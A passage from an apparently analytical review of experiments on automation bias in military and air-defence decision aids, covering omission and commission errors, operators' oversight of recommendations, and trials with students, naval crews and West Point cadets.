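| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| Gave a wrong recommendation | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The aid prevented about nine missed events on balance and caused about four wrong actions, a net gain of five correct responses. If a wrong action does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a missed event, people would have been better off without the aid. Neither kind of mistake did any harm in the experiment, but in an air-defence room the ratio of harms could be well above or below 2.3.

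### Why people follow wrong advice

Skitka's participants followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations even though they underestimated its accuracy, so overestimating the software does not appear to explain their errors. The aid was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in its recommendations, but those who used it estimated both figures at about 82%.

Participants' sense of responsibility seems to have mattered more. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Those who thought the aid often gave wrong recommendations made fewer errors of both kinds. Doubting the aid may have led them to check it more, or checking it more may have shown them more of its mistakes.

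Later experiments on automated aids suggest three ways people can end up following wrong advice. They may leave some of the evidence unchecked, notice evidence that contradicts the advice but discount it, or look straight at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Moving the evidence closer to the button would help mainly with the first problem.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether adding a second person would reduce errors. The 144 students formed 48 one-person crews and 48 two-person crews. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. The second student made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across all crews, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations.

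Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them helped crews reject wrong recommendations. Crews with this training still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. The training did not help them with events that the aid failed to announce. Telling crews that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each one.

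The result for pairs is worrying for control rooms that rely on a second person to catch errors, because a colleague at the next console usually has other work to do, like the students who were given multiplication problems. A second person whose only job is to check might do better, but the experiment did not test this.

### Describing the situation or recommending an action

A status display describes the situation and leaves the choice of action to the operator, while a command display recommends an action. Cummings and Guerlain recount an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots who had to handle ice buildup in flight. Pilots with a decision aid did better than pilots without one when its advice was accurate, but worse when it was wrong. Sarter and Schroeder recommended using status displays unless the decision aid is perfectly reliable.

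That standard seems too strict, because no decision aid for air defence will ever be perfectly reliable. Suppose a command display does an amount of good g each time it is right and an amount of harm h each time it is wrong, compared with a status display. If a share e of its recommendations are wrong, it is the better choice on average when:

(1 − e) × g > e × h, or equivalently e < g / (g + h)

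If a wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as a right one does good, the command display is worth having as long as fewer than about 9% of its recommendations are wrong. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the limit is about 1%. Both the benefit and the harm depend on the operators, since an operator who catches most wrong recommendations reduces the harm. Status displays can also mislead, because an operator who chooses an action unaided will still choose badly if the display labels an airliner as hostile.

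Several other experiments have compared software that describes with software that recommends. Jamieson and Skraaning, who criticize predictions from this kind of research, discuss a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. In the meta-analysis, a design counted as more automated if the software did more at a given stage of the task or took over a later stage, such as choosing the action. The meta-analysis calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, from +1 if more automation always went with better performance to −1 if it always went with worse.

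While the automation worked, people generally performed better with more of it, with an average correlation of 0.51 over 16 experiments. When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, they performed worse if they had had more automation, with an average correlation of −0.34 over nine experiments. Both effects were stronger in six experiments that compared software supporting the analysis of information with software that also supported the choice of action, as one-click recommendations do. In those experiments, the average correlation was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down.

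The −0.90 appears to rest on just two experiments, because the other four reported no results for people taking over after a breakdown, so it is probably weaker evidence against recommendations than it looks. The method also ignores the size of effects, so a design that was slightly but reliably better counts as much as one that was twice as good.

Operators usually notice when software stops working, but a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. In an experiment with a diagnostic aid, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than the sudden loss of advice did. This is one reason to display the software's confidence. It also means that the correlations for breakdowns probably understate the risk from a one-click recommendation.

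### One operator and four drones

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, compared management by exception with three other kinds of support in a simulation where one person supervised four armed drones. They used the Multi-Modal Watchstation, the type of console that Kieras and Santoro modelled. Each of the 12 participants, most of them air force officers or officer trainees, flew two half-hour missions with 19 targets. The orders changed seven times in the quieter mission and 13 times in the busier one.

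Three participants worked with each kind of support:

- a table of each drone's targets, deadlines and arrival times
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline, plus warnings of busy periods and recommendations to postpone particular targets
- the timeline, plus software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator cancelled the action, with up to 30 seconds' notice

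The last of these is management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues did not include a group that used management by consent for firing weapons, because they considered it too similar to management by exception. So the experiment did not test one-click recommendations in the strict sense.

In the busier mission, the group with management by exception scored significantly higher than the group with recommendations. The other two groups scored in between and did not differ significantly from the top group. The low score for recommendations surprised the researchers, who had expected them to help.

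The software's recommendations caused the trouble. The operator had to ask permission to postpone a target, and the chance of getting it was 1 − e^(−t/450), where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. This gives about an 86% chance fifteen minutes ahead, 49% five minutes ahead and 12% one minute ahead. Even a granted request could cause a new conflict later. Participants did not know the formula, but they did know that it was better to ask early. They often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited for attention. The warnings also led them to rearrange the whole schedule when they should have been dealing with the next few minutes.

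This problem differs from automation bias because the participants were working hard on the advice, which created more work than it saved. Accepting a recommendation with a single click would have helped little if the operator then had to deal with the recommendation's effects on the rest of the schedule. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this result may be specific to their design, which did not limit how many busy periods the software could point out or show how uncertain its predictions were.

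### What management by exception cost

Mitchell and colleagues present wrong strikes as a drawback of management by exception. A strike counted as wrong if the drone hit a target that new orders had already removed from the list. The group with management by exception made more of these mistakes than the two groups in the middle, but the group with the plain table made the most. Only eight wrong strikes occurred across all groups, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With three people in each group, the experiment was too small to show which arrangement is safest.

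Participants correctly called off an automatic arming or firing action 13 times. They used the veto box five times, and the other eight times they removed the target from the drone's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the situation and weren't just clicking on boxes as they appeared. That is plausible, but the evidence covers only the occasions when someone intervened.

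Mitchell and colleagues also rated this group's situation awareness highest, but the ratings partly reflected the software's performance. They were based on measures such as missed targets and the time drones spent circling over a target, and software that fires on schedule reduces both regardless of what the operator knows. The researchers had also tested awareness directly by asking participants questions during the missions. The answers did not agree with the ratings, and the researchers used the ratings.

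The most useful finding for console design is that drones waited mainly because the operator had not realised they needed attention. This accounted for 63% of waiting time in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one. Planning and giving commands accounted for much less, so a faster way to enter commands would have removed only a small part of the delay. Santoro and Kieras's simulated crew also gained mostly from software that found the tasks.

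*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviews several experiments on approval and veto. Ruff and colleagues found that operators supervising up to four drones performed better under management by consent, where the system acts only with the operator's approval, than under management by exception, where it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. They also had better situation awareness and more trust in the system. Dunlap and colleagues used management by consent for groups of four, six and eight combat drones that proposed their own targets and routes. Operators got used to accepting the proposals, which were usually correct, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets under the higher levels of automation. Requiring approval may well be the better rule, but it does not guarantee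 that the operator considers each proposal.

### Does the work get lighter?

The experiments provide surprisingly little evidence that these aids reduce workload. Skitka's participants found the task equally difficult with and without the monitoring aid and reported the same effort. They also did no better at the joystick task with the aid, so it does not seem to have freed much attention for that task.

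Mitchell and colleagues used a version of the NASA-TLX without the question about physical demand and found no significant difference in workload between the four kinds of support. They also timed how quickly participants answered questions in a chat window, as a measure of spare capacity. Participants with management by exception were no faster than those with the plain table, even though the software did all their arming and firing. Mitchell and colleagues think these participants needed extra mental effort to keep track of what the software was doing.

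The results of the 2014 meta-analysis were also mixed. Of 12 experiments that asked people about their workload, six found that it fell with more automation, two found that it rose and four found no relationship. The average correlation was −0.24, which was not statistically significant. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on driving as mixed, with some studies reporting that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of workload and others that it left workload about the same as in manual driving.

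The likely reason is that an aid replaces the operator's original task with the task of supervising the aid. This should save work if the original task was long and tedious, like composing an engagement order field by field, but supervising the aid may take as much effort as pressing a button when a gauge turns red. Experiments with simple tasks may therefore underestimate how much work a one-click recommendation saves in a real control room.

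### From students to operators

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated Skitka's first experiment as grounds for alarm about modern cockpits. However, the participants were students using a basic simulator, and people with years of training might behave differently.

Some experiments with professionals suggest that training does not remove the problem. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) tested air traffic controllers with software that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. With reliable software, the controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than by hand. With imperfect software, they performed significantly worse. They also felt more confident about working without the software when it was imperfect, so they seem to have noticed its weakness without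 being able to make up for it.

BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, so their mistakes fell from about 13 to fewer than 4 per 100 diagnoses. Almost half of the remaining mistakes, fewer than 2 per 100 diagnoses, came from automation bias. Results like this make it hard to argue for removing a good recommendation just because people follow it too readily.

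The error rates in these experiments are much less realistic than the participants. Skitka's aid made a mistake on 12 of 100 events, and the ranking in the Tomahawk experiment was wrong for half of the students who used it. Researchers need frequent errors because they can't keep volunteers for months waiting for one. According to signal detection theory, people should catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, so operators of very reliable software may follow more than 65% of its wrong recommendations.

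Rarer errors also do less damage in total. Suppose Skitka's aid had made half as many mistakes of each kind and participants had responded to each kind of event as before. People would then have been better off without the aid only if a wrong action was more than about 5.5 times as harmful as a missed event, instead of 2.3 times. If participants had also followed every wrong recommendation, instead of 65% of them, the threshold would still have been 3.6 times. So a more reliable aid can be worth having even if it makes its users less vigilant.

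Laboratory experiments also can't reproduce the stakes of a military control room. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the drone operators earned $10 an hour, with a $50 prize for the best performer. In a real control room, operators might check recommendations more carefully for fear of killing the wrong people, or less carefully for fear of letting a missile through, particularly if they would have to explain afterwards why they overruled the computer.

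Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in essentially unpredictable ways. Using experts as participants would not answer this objection. It is convincing about how often people follow wrong recommendations, since there is no reason why a warship's crew should do so at the same rate as students watching three or four gauges. It is less convincing about whether people tend to follow them at all, because studies have found this tendency in students, pilots, air traffic controllers and doctors doing quite different work. A designer who expects military operators not to have it would need evidence from military operators.

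## Simulator trials with naval and radar crews

In a crew simulator, trained operators sit at realistic consoles and work through a scripted scenario, usually for 20 minutes to two hours. Experienced crews are hard to get, so the trials are small. Most also compare one console with another and don't plant wrong recommendations among the right ones. The trials are therefore better evidence of whether an aid helps a crew than of whether the crew would notice its mistakes.

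### What officers got wrong without an aid

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The programme focused on the two people in a warship's combat information centre who decide whether to fire, the commanding officer and the tactical action officer. Before testing an aid, the researchers looked at what went wrong with existing displays.

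*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins and Kowalski, 1993) describes pilot sessions in which ten teams worked through scenarios set in the Persian Gulf, with aircraft that were deliberately hard to identify. Observers recorded 148 errors. The most common was losing the tactical picture, which happened 33 times. In another 21 cases nobody acted on a message within the team, and in 15 the team was slow to notice or respond to an important aircraft or ship. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave the track number of a neutral aircraft when they meant one they had declared hostile. A one-click recommendation would prevent this because the software fills in the number, but it wouldn't help if the software had confused the two tracks.

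Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, report a more controlled experiment with six pairs of active-duty officers. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest and many more in the background. Navy personnel working for the researchers filled the other four positions, because the quality of the supporting crew had varied a lot in the pilot sessions. The pairs made an average of 14 errors, apparently per scenario, that could have led to loss of life or serious political embarrassment. They took only about half of the actions the rules of engagement required.

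In most of these errors, the officers failed to act, for example by not warning an approaching aircraft or not defending the ship once the aircraft was close enough to fire. A second large group came from lost situation awareness, and 29% of those errors were wrong warnings, such as warning an aircraft still inside its own country's airspace. Only two errors were wrong engagements. The researchers counted both as errors because the officers had skipped the identification or the warnings, not necessarily because they should have held their fire.

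Many of the errors were failures of memory. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and misremembered which aircraft they had warned. The displays showed only current values, so to notice a descent, an officer cycling through three or four tracks a minute had to remember an aircraft's earlier altitude, say 14,000 feet, and subtract its current one.

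Some officers also kept their first threat assessment throughout a scenario regardless of new information, or judged a track by old intelligence and by what similar tracks had done. Liebhaber and Feher likewise saw no sign that officers abandoned their first guess about an aircraft.

The officers' performance in these trials is a low standard for an aid to beat, because the researchers deliberately overloaded the scenarios. Officers at sea would probably do better most of the time.

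### An aid that was meant to leave the decision to people

The design of the TADMUS aid drew on an earlier analysis of 14 real incidents involving Aegis cruisers. Of the 183 decisions in them, 103 were judgements about what was happening. Officers made about 87% of these judgements by recognising a familiar pattern, and the rest by constructing a story to explain puzzling facts. The other 80 decisions were about what to do. For these, officers nearly always recognised a suitable action, and they compared several options in only about 5% of cases. The researchers concluded that the difficult part was understanding the situation and that the action usually followed, so an aid should focus on supporting that understanding.

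They therefore adopted the rule that the system should support decisions, not automate them. The system was to leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers and avoid filtering or heavily processing the data. Hutchins and Kowalski had previously planned for the aid to hide tracks that were unlikely to matter. According to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, officers who tried early versions said they wanted access to the raw data when deciding whether to engage.

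Hutchins and colleagues also argued, on more theoretical grounds, that an officer who receives a bare instruction to engage has to work backwards to the situation that would justify it, and would want to list reasons before giving the order. With a status display, the officer starts from the situation. They argued that because the consequences are so severe, the user must be able to verify whatever the system recommends.

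The aid consisted of several panels on one screen. A track history panel showed the selected aircraft from the side, plotting its altitude against its distance from the ship. It also showed the aircraft's past path and the range of both sides' weapons, so an officer could see a descent or a dangerous approach without remembering or subtracting numbers. Other panels summarised the track's data, compared it with typical values for threats and non-threats, and listed the most important tracks with their latest alerts.

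The response manager was a timeline of planned responses to the selected track, laid out by distance from the ship. Each response, such as sending a warning or jamming the aircraft's radar, had a bar running from the earliest to the latest point at which it would be effective. A moving pointer marked the aircraft's current position, and colours distinguished completed actions from pending ones. If the bar for a warning ran from 40 to 20 nautical miles, the officer would have 2.4 minutes to send it to an aircraft approaching at 500 knots.

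This panel comes closest to a recommendation. The bar names the action to take, and the pointer shows part of the reason, which is that the aircraft is now at the right distance. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to avoid a "checklist mentality" that removed individual initiative. The timeline might help with this because, unlike a one-click recommendation, it shows what comes before and after the current step and reminds the officer of an action without offering to carry it out.

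The basis for assessment panel was meant to help officers validate the software's assessment of a track, such as threat or non-threat. It showed the assessment, the evidence for and against it, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, an officer might have to assume that an aircraft was carrying a weapon to regard it as a threat. Morrison and colleagues suggest that the officer could then send a friendly aircraft to check. The list of assumptions seems especially useful because, unlike the evidence, it gives the officer something to check outside the system.

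The aid did not strictly follow its own rule, because it rated threats and ranked tracks by priority, which are judgements rather than raw data. In the terms of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, it automated much of the analysis but little of the choice of action.

### Eight teams with the aid and without it

Morrison and colleagues tested the aid with eight teams of experienced naval officers in a simulated combat information centre. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the aid added, for a total of 32 runs. The researchers varied the order to even out the effects of practice. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with little time and a large number of tracks, many of them ambiguous.

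At set moments, the researchers asked the officers which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, the teams named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. The aid made no real difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks were obvious by then. Finding these tracks early leaves teams more possible responses and more time to coordinate them.

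Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They did not warn more aircraft or illuminate more of them with radar, although the rules of engagement called for both. Several experts told the researchers that a commander who understood the situation well might reasonably avoid such provocative steps. If they are right, the number of warnings isn't evidence for or against the aid.

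Crews talked less when they had the aid. Morrison and colleagues summarise this as significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but in their detailed results the significant drop was in messages that passed on sensor data, which the officers could now read for themselves. Clarifying messages made up about 20% of the total, and that share did not change noticeably. Fewer of them were about an aircraft's speed, altitude, radar emissions or identity, and somewhat more were about ambiguous orders, although the increase was not significant. The researchers think it occurred because officers with the aid referred to tracks more precisely, which made vague orders more noticeable.

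Less talk is probably good when it means reading out fewer altitudes. But a spoken report also gives a colleague a chance to point out a wrong number, and the trial did not measure whether crews caught fewer such mistakes.

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the aid and found that they were in 66% of the samples. The officers rated the aid's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They looked mostly at the upper half of the screen, which showed the track summary, track history and response manager. The evidence panel was in the lower half. Officers said the panel helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to use it. That is a sensible way to use it, but it suggests that the display designed for validation would get the least attention in the busiest minutes, when recommendations would arrive fastest.

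The trial has several limits as evidence about one-click recommendations. The teams used an earlier version of the system than the one the paper describes. It had no map of its own, and it included the comparison with typical values, which officers disliked and the designers later dropped. The researchers could not separate the effects of individual panels, such as the timeline and the evidence panel. They attribute lower workload to the aid but give no workload scores, and they report no test of what happened when its threat assessment was wrong. Officers asked for a way to override the aid's assessments and priorities, so they evidently did not always agree with them.

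In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (1999), Johnston, Paris and Smith proposed a larger study that would have filled some of these gaps. It would compare eight six-person teams on ordinary displays with eight teams that had both the aid and special training in decision-making and teamwork. Everyone would fill in the NASA-TLX after each scenario. An eye tracker would record where the tactical action officer was looking, 250 times a second, and the researchers would relate the officer's gaze to pupil size at critical moments. When the paper was written, four teams had completed the experiment.

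The eye tracking is the most interesting part of the plan because it could show whether an officer consulted the evidence before acting. The comparison between the groups is less useful for judging the aid, because the second group had two days of preparation and testing while the first had one, and a better result could come from the training or the extra practice. Johnston and colleagues had put five more teams through the scenarios with the aid and no training, but mainly to refine their procedure.

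### A console that recommended the next task

The Multi-Modal Watchstation's task manager went further than the TADMUS aid by recommending tasks and drafting the messages for them. Santoro and Kieras tested the console with simulated crews, and human crews also used it in a trial.

Osga compared eight crews on the Navy's existing Aegis consoles with eight crews on the new console. The Aegis crews had nine members each, and the others had five. Six of the smaller crews used a basic version of the new console, which had better displays but lacked some of the decision aids. The other two used the full version with the task manager.

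Track 132 in the scenario gradually showed signs of hostile intent and eventually attacked. The table shows how many crews responded at each stage.

| Console | Crews | Noticed the key changes in its flight | Queried or warned it | Engaged after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 8 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| New console, basic version | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| New console, full version | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

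The difference between the old console and the new one is very large. But the crews with the basic version did as well on this track as those with the full version, so the task manager can't be the main reason. Better displays are a more likely explanation. Between them, the two crews with the full version missed only one report of a new track. Osga thinks the added aids may reduce missed tasks and speed up decisions, but says there is too little data for a firm conclusion.

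Expert observers rated the workload of both kinds of crew on a seven-point scale and found no sign that the smaller crews were overloaded. However, the observers knew which console each crew was using, and the two sets of trials were about a year apart. The performance of the Aegis crews also varied so much that Osga calculated that a proper statistical test would require more than 20 teams. It is still impressive that five people did the work of nine without obvious strain, even if this was partly due to the displays.

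A smaller crew also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. The trial showed that five people could keep up with the scenario, but it included no wrong recommendations, so it can't show how well the crew would catch them.

Another Navy experiment with a task manager for air defence examined situation awareness directly. The operators may have had some difficulty understanding what the tracks meant and what they would do next, which are the higher levels of awareness. The finding is tentative, but it fits the worry about passive processing. An operator can follow a task list to query one aircraft and then warn another without learning what the two are doing together. An operator who has to search the map for tasks sees the whole situation while searching.

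Judging by the operators' comments, the most promising feature seemed to be a timeline that showed the recommended tasks in general order and a history of the actions already taken. The timeline in the TADMUS aid was also among the panels that officers used most. A timeline may appeal to operators because it restores some of the context that a single recommendation leaves out, such as why a task comes up now and whether it follows from what the crew has done so far. Neither trial tested whether people with a timeline catch more errors, but this would be fairly easy to test.

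### Dutch trials of automation that adapts to workload

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried a different arrangement, in which the software takes over more of the work when the operator has too much to do. Under the system that de Greef and Arciszewski describe in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, the operator and the software each assess every track separately, and the system stores both assessments. It can then treat a track in one of four ways:

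- **Advice:** the operator can look up the software's assessment with a key press or a click.
- **Consent:** the software also alerts the operator when the two assessments differ.
- **Veto:** the software acts on its own assessment and informs the operator, who can intervene.
- **System:** the software takes over the task entirely.

At the lowest level, a click asks for advice instead of accepting it. The second level differs from management by consent, despite its name, because the operator has already made a judgement and the software only points out a disagreement. Its advantage over a one-click recommendation is that the operator can't adopt the software's view without first forming their own. But it takes more work, and it won't reveal a mistake that the operator and the software both make because they rely on the same faulty track.

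The software decides when to help by looking for signs of overload. It counts the disagreements the operator has not dealt with and measures how long the operator takes to respond to alerts. It also considers the number of tracks and how many are unknown, suspect or hostile, since these take more thought. A separate safeguard covers single urgent cases, such as a hostile missile within a certain distance that no one has engaged.

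Operators most need the software to take over when they are overloaded, which is also when they are least able to supervise it. If the system moves a track to the veto level because the operator is falling behind, the operator probably won't have time to consider a veto either. That may be acceptable for routine identification, but it would be harder to accept for engagements.

A first experiment tested part of the method for estimating workload. Eighteen university students monitored and identified tracks in three scenarios of a simplified naval task. The scenarios had 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. The students' ratings of their own workload rose clearly from each scenario to the next. So the number and type of tracks indicate how hard the job feels, at least to students and over such a wide range.

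The second experiment involved four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy, all with several years of operational experience. After a day of training, each worked alone at a console with four touch screens, building up a picture of the traffic around the ship and defending the ship against threats. The scenarios lasted about 20 minutes each. Two were fairly traditional air and surface warfare, and two were about smuggling, with the possibility of a terrorist attack.

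The participants performed better when the automation adapted to them than when it did not. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, a journal article on the evaluation, reports a 60% overall gain in efficiency, a 65% gain in the more complicated asymmetrical scenarios, and no negative side effects. Part of the gain probably arose simply because the software handled some of the tracks itself. With eight participants and short scenarios, the trial could also easily have missed rare side effects, such as an unnoticed wrong identification.

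The participants performed better with the adaptive system, but they did not report lower workload, and their trust in it did not differ. De Greef and Arciszewski found a likely reason in the runs without adaptation. In those runs, participants fell further behind in the smuggling scenarios, which contained more ambiguous tracks, than in the traditional scenarios. They had more tracks waiting to be identified, left more alerts unanswered, and took longer to respond to identification alerts. Yet they rated their workload about the same in both.

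The participants seem to have kept their effort at a comfortable level by doing less of the job. De Greef and Arciszewski think that they concentrated on a smaller area around the ship and accepted the risk of not identifying everything else. One participant said that he should have given the highest workload rating for much of the time, because he had not finished the work. This approach is reasonable during an eight-hour watch, when nobody knows how long the busy period will last. But it means that an experienced operator may report a comfortable workload while many tracks remain unchecked.

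Warfare officers also left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, mainly in the harder scenarios. On a real ship, the officer handles the difficult cases while the assistant completes the tactical picture, so the officers, who worked alone in the trial, were probably leaving the easy tracks as they would for an assistant. Unanswered alerts in a single-operator trial can therefore reflect a sound working habit rather than neglect.

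### A filter that overlooked some of the targets

Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025) tested a filter with radar operators that enlarges important targets on a map and fades the rest. The filter directs attention but does not recommend an action. The researchers simulated the AI's decisions by choosing in advance which targets to highlight. They report the test in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology written with the defence company Saab.

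Five of the six participants were Saab employees with military operational experience of such systems, and the sixth was a human factors engineer who replaced an operator who had cancelled. Participants saw a map with 150 targets. Every ten seconds, black rings appeared around five targets, which the participant had to click. Each round lasted a minute, so the highest possible score was 30.

In half of these rounds the filter was on, but it highlighted only three of the five ringed targets and faded the other two along with everything else. Hallenberg and Palmgren designed it this way to test whether a filter is still worth having when it hides some relevant information, since one that always picked out the right targets would obviously help.

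To raise the workload, the experimenters played a recording of spoken letters, one every two seconds, during some rounds. In the easier version, called 1-back, participants had to notice when a letter matched the one just before it. In the harder version, 2-back, they had to compare each letter with the one two places earlier. The table shows how many participants found more targets with the filter and how many found more without it.

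| Listening task | Better with filter | Better without filter | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1-back | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2-back | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Hallenberg and Palmgren conclude that the filter made little difference at low workload and improved performance at high workload. They found the largest benefit with the 2-back task. The counts alone only weakly support this conclusion, since four people also did better with the filter in the easiest condition. If the filter had no effect, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still occur about 38% of the time.

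The participants' sense of control changed more clearly. With no listening task, all six felt at least as much in control without the filter as with it, even though most scored better with it. With the 2-back task, their ratings of control were higher with the filter. This suggests that operators might welcome an aid when they are busy but find it intrusive when they are not, which is a reason to let them switch it on and off.

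For a control room, which targets people miss matters more than the total score. In the rounds with a listening task, participants found every highlighted target. The ringed targets that the filter had faded were harder to find than ringed targets on the ordinary map. This can happen without lowering the total score. Suppose that someone finds 24 of 30 targets, or 80%, without the filter. With the filter, the same person finds all 18 highlighted targets but only 6 of the 12 faded ones. The total is still 24, but the person now misses 50% of the faded targets instead of 20%.

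These misses resemble omission errors, and whether they are worth accepting depends on which targets the filter fades. The operator gains if it tends to fade the less urgent ones, but is worse off than with no filter if it fades an attacking aircraft because the aircraft is behaving like an airliner. The test couldn't distinguish between these cases because it counted all the ringed targets equally.

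Participants also misjudged their own performance. When they did only the listening task, moving from 1-back to 2-back lowered their scores by 0 to 17%, but it lowered their ratings of how well they had done by 20 to 70%. The Dutch officers had the opposite problem, because their ratings stayed level while their work piled up.

The researchers had told participants to assume that the AI was right, so the test is weak evidence of whether operators would trust a real one. In earlier interviews, operators with military experience remained sceptical even with that instruction. They kept asking what the AI based its priorities on, and they wanted to be able to override it or turn it off.

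Those interviews also covered a design in which the AI could change any of several windows on the screen. Operators could follow a change in one window, but changes in two at once confused them, and when three changed together they missed all three. Hallenberg and Palmgren recommend making the changes one after another. The same may well apply to recommendations that arrive together, since an operator who can't tell what has changed can't check it.

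## Trials of AI advice with cadets and battle managers

Most of the crew trials did not give participants wrong advice, so they cannot show how often military people follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave wrong advice to cadets at West Point, the academy that trains many of the US Army's future officers, but the task was much simpler than running an air-defence console. The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in demanding scenarios with working battle managers, who direct aircraft and assign weapons from a control room, but its published results are mostly about speed.

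### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

The West Point experiment was a survey of about 12 minutes, run in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a very small grade bonus.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten more aircraft, which were partly obscured.

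After most answers, participants saw advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The software chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In about one case in nine, participants instead learned that their team couldn't reach them, and their first answer stood.

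The comparison group came from an earlier run of the same experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. *Bending the automation bias curve* (2024) reports that people with a little AI background were the most prone to automation bias, and that the tendency levelled off among those with the most background. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. The finding for people with the most background is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly. For the comparison with West Point, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

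The main analysis covers only the five easier aircraft. In the harder pictures, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice by looking.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| AI wrong, participant switched to its answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| AI right, participant did not switch to its answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
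| Estimated rate of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often wrong advice misled participants, because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. The rates in the last row of the table are about twice as high because they cover only trials in which the AI was wrong, which was about half the time. They come from a regression on the 870 such trials with the necessary data, adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, AI background and trust in AI.

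For a control room, 8.3% is the more useful figure because it estimates the error rate when a recommendation is wrong. It is rather uncertain, since the cadets made only 20 of these errors, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The public's interval, 15.0% to 21.3%, does not overlap with it, so the difference between the groups is fairly well supported.

The figures of about 45% are much harder to interpret, because they almost certainly include trials in which the participant was right the first time, saw that the AI agreed and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues interpret the figures as algorithm aversion. But if the AI was right in about half of the trials, cadets "rejected" its correct advice in about 90% of those trials. These could all be real rejections only if the cadets' first answers were wrong at least that often, and they had been right in 77% of the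 practice rounds.

So the experiment does not show that cadets were more inclined to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, although Kahn and colleagues conclude this. It also doesn't show that the two groups were equally averse. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets needed the AI's correction in roughly 60 trials and took it in about half of them, while the public took it in about a fifth. These estimates are very rough because they depend on how many trials had correct advice, but they suggest that cadets may have handled both good and bad advice better than the public.

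Kahn and colleagues warn that participants who did not switch may have been confident in their first answer rather than distrustful of the AI. They did not ask participants how confident they were before showing them the advice, though doing so would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and AI training made the cadets better judges of when to rely on a machine, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI and were more wary of it. More of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 27 percentage points, whereas more cadets disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

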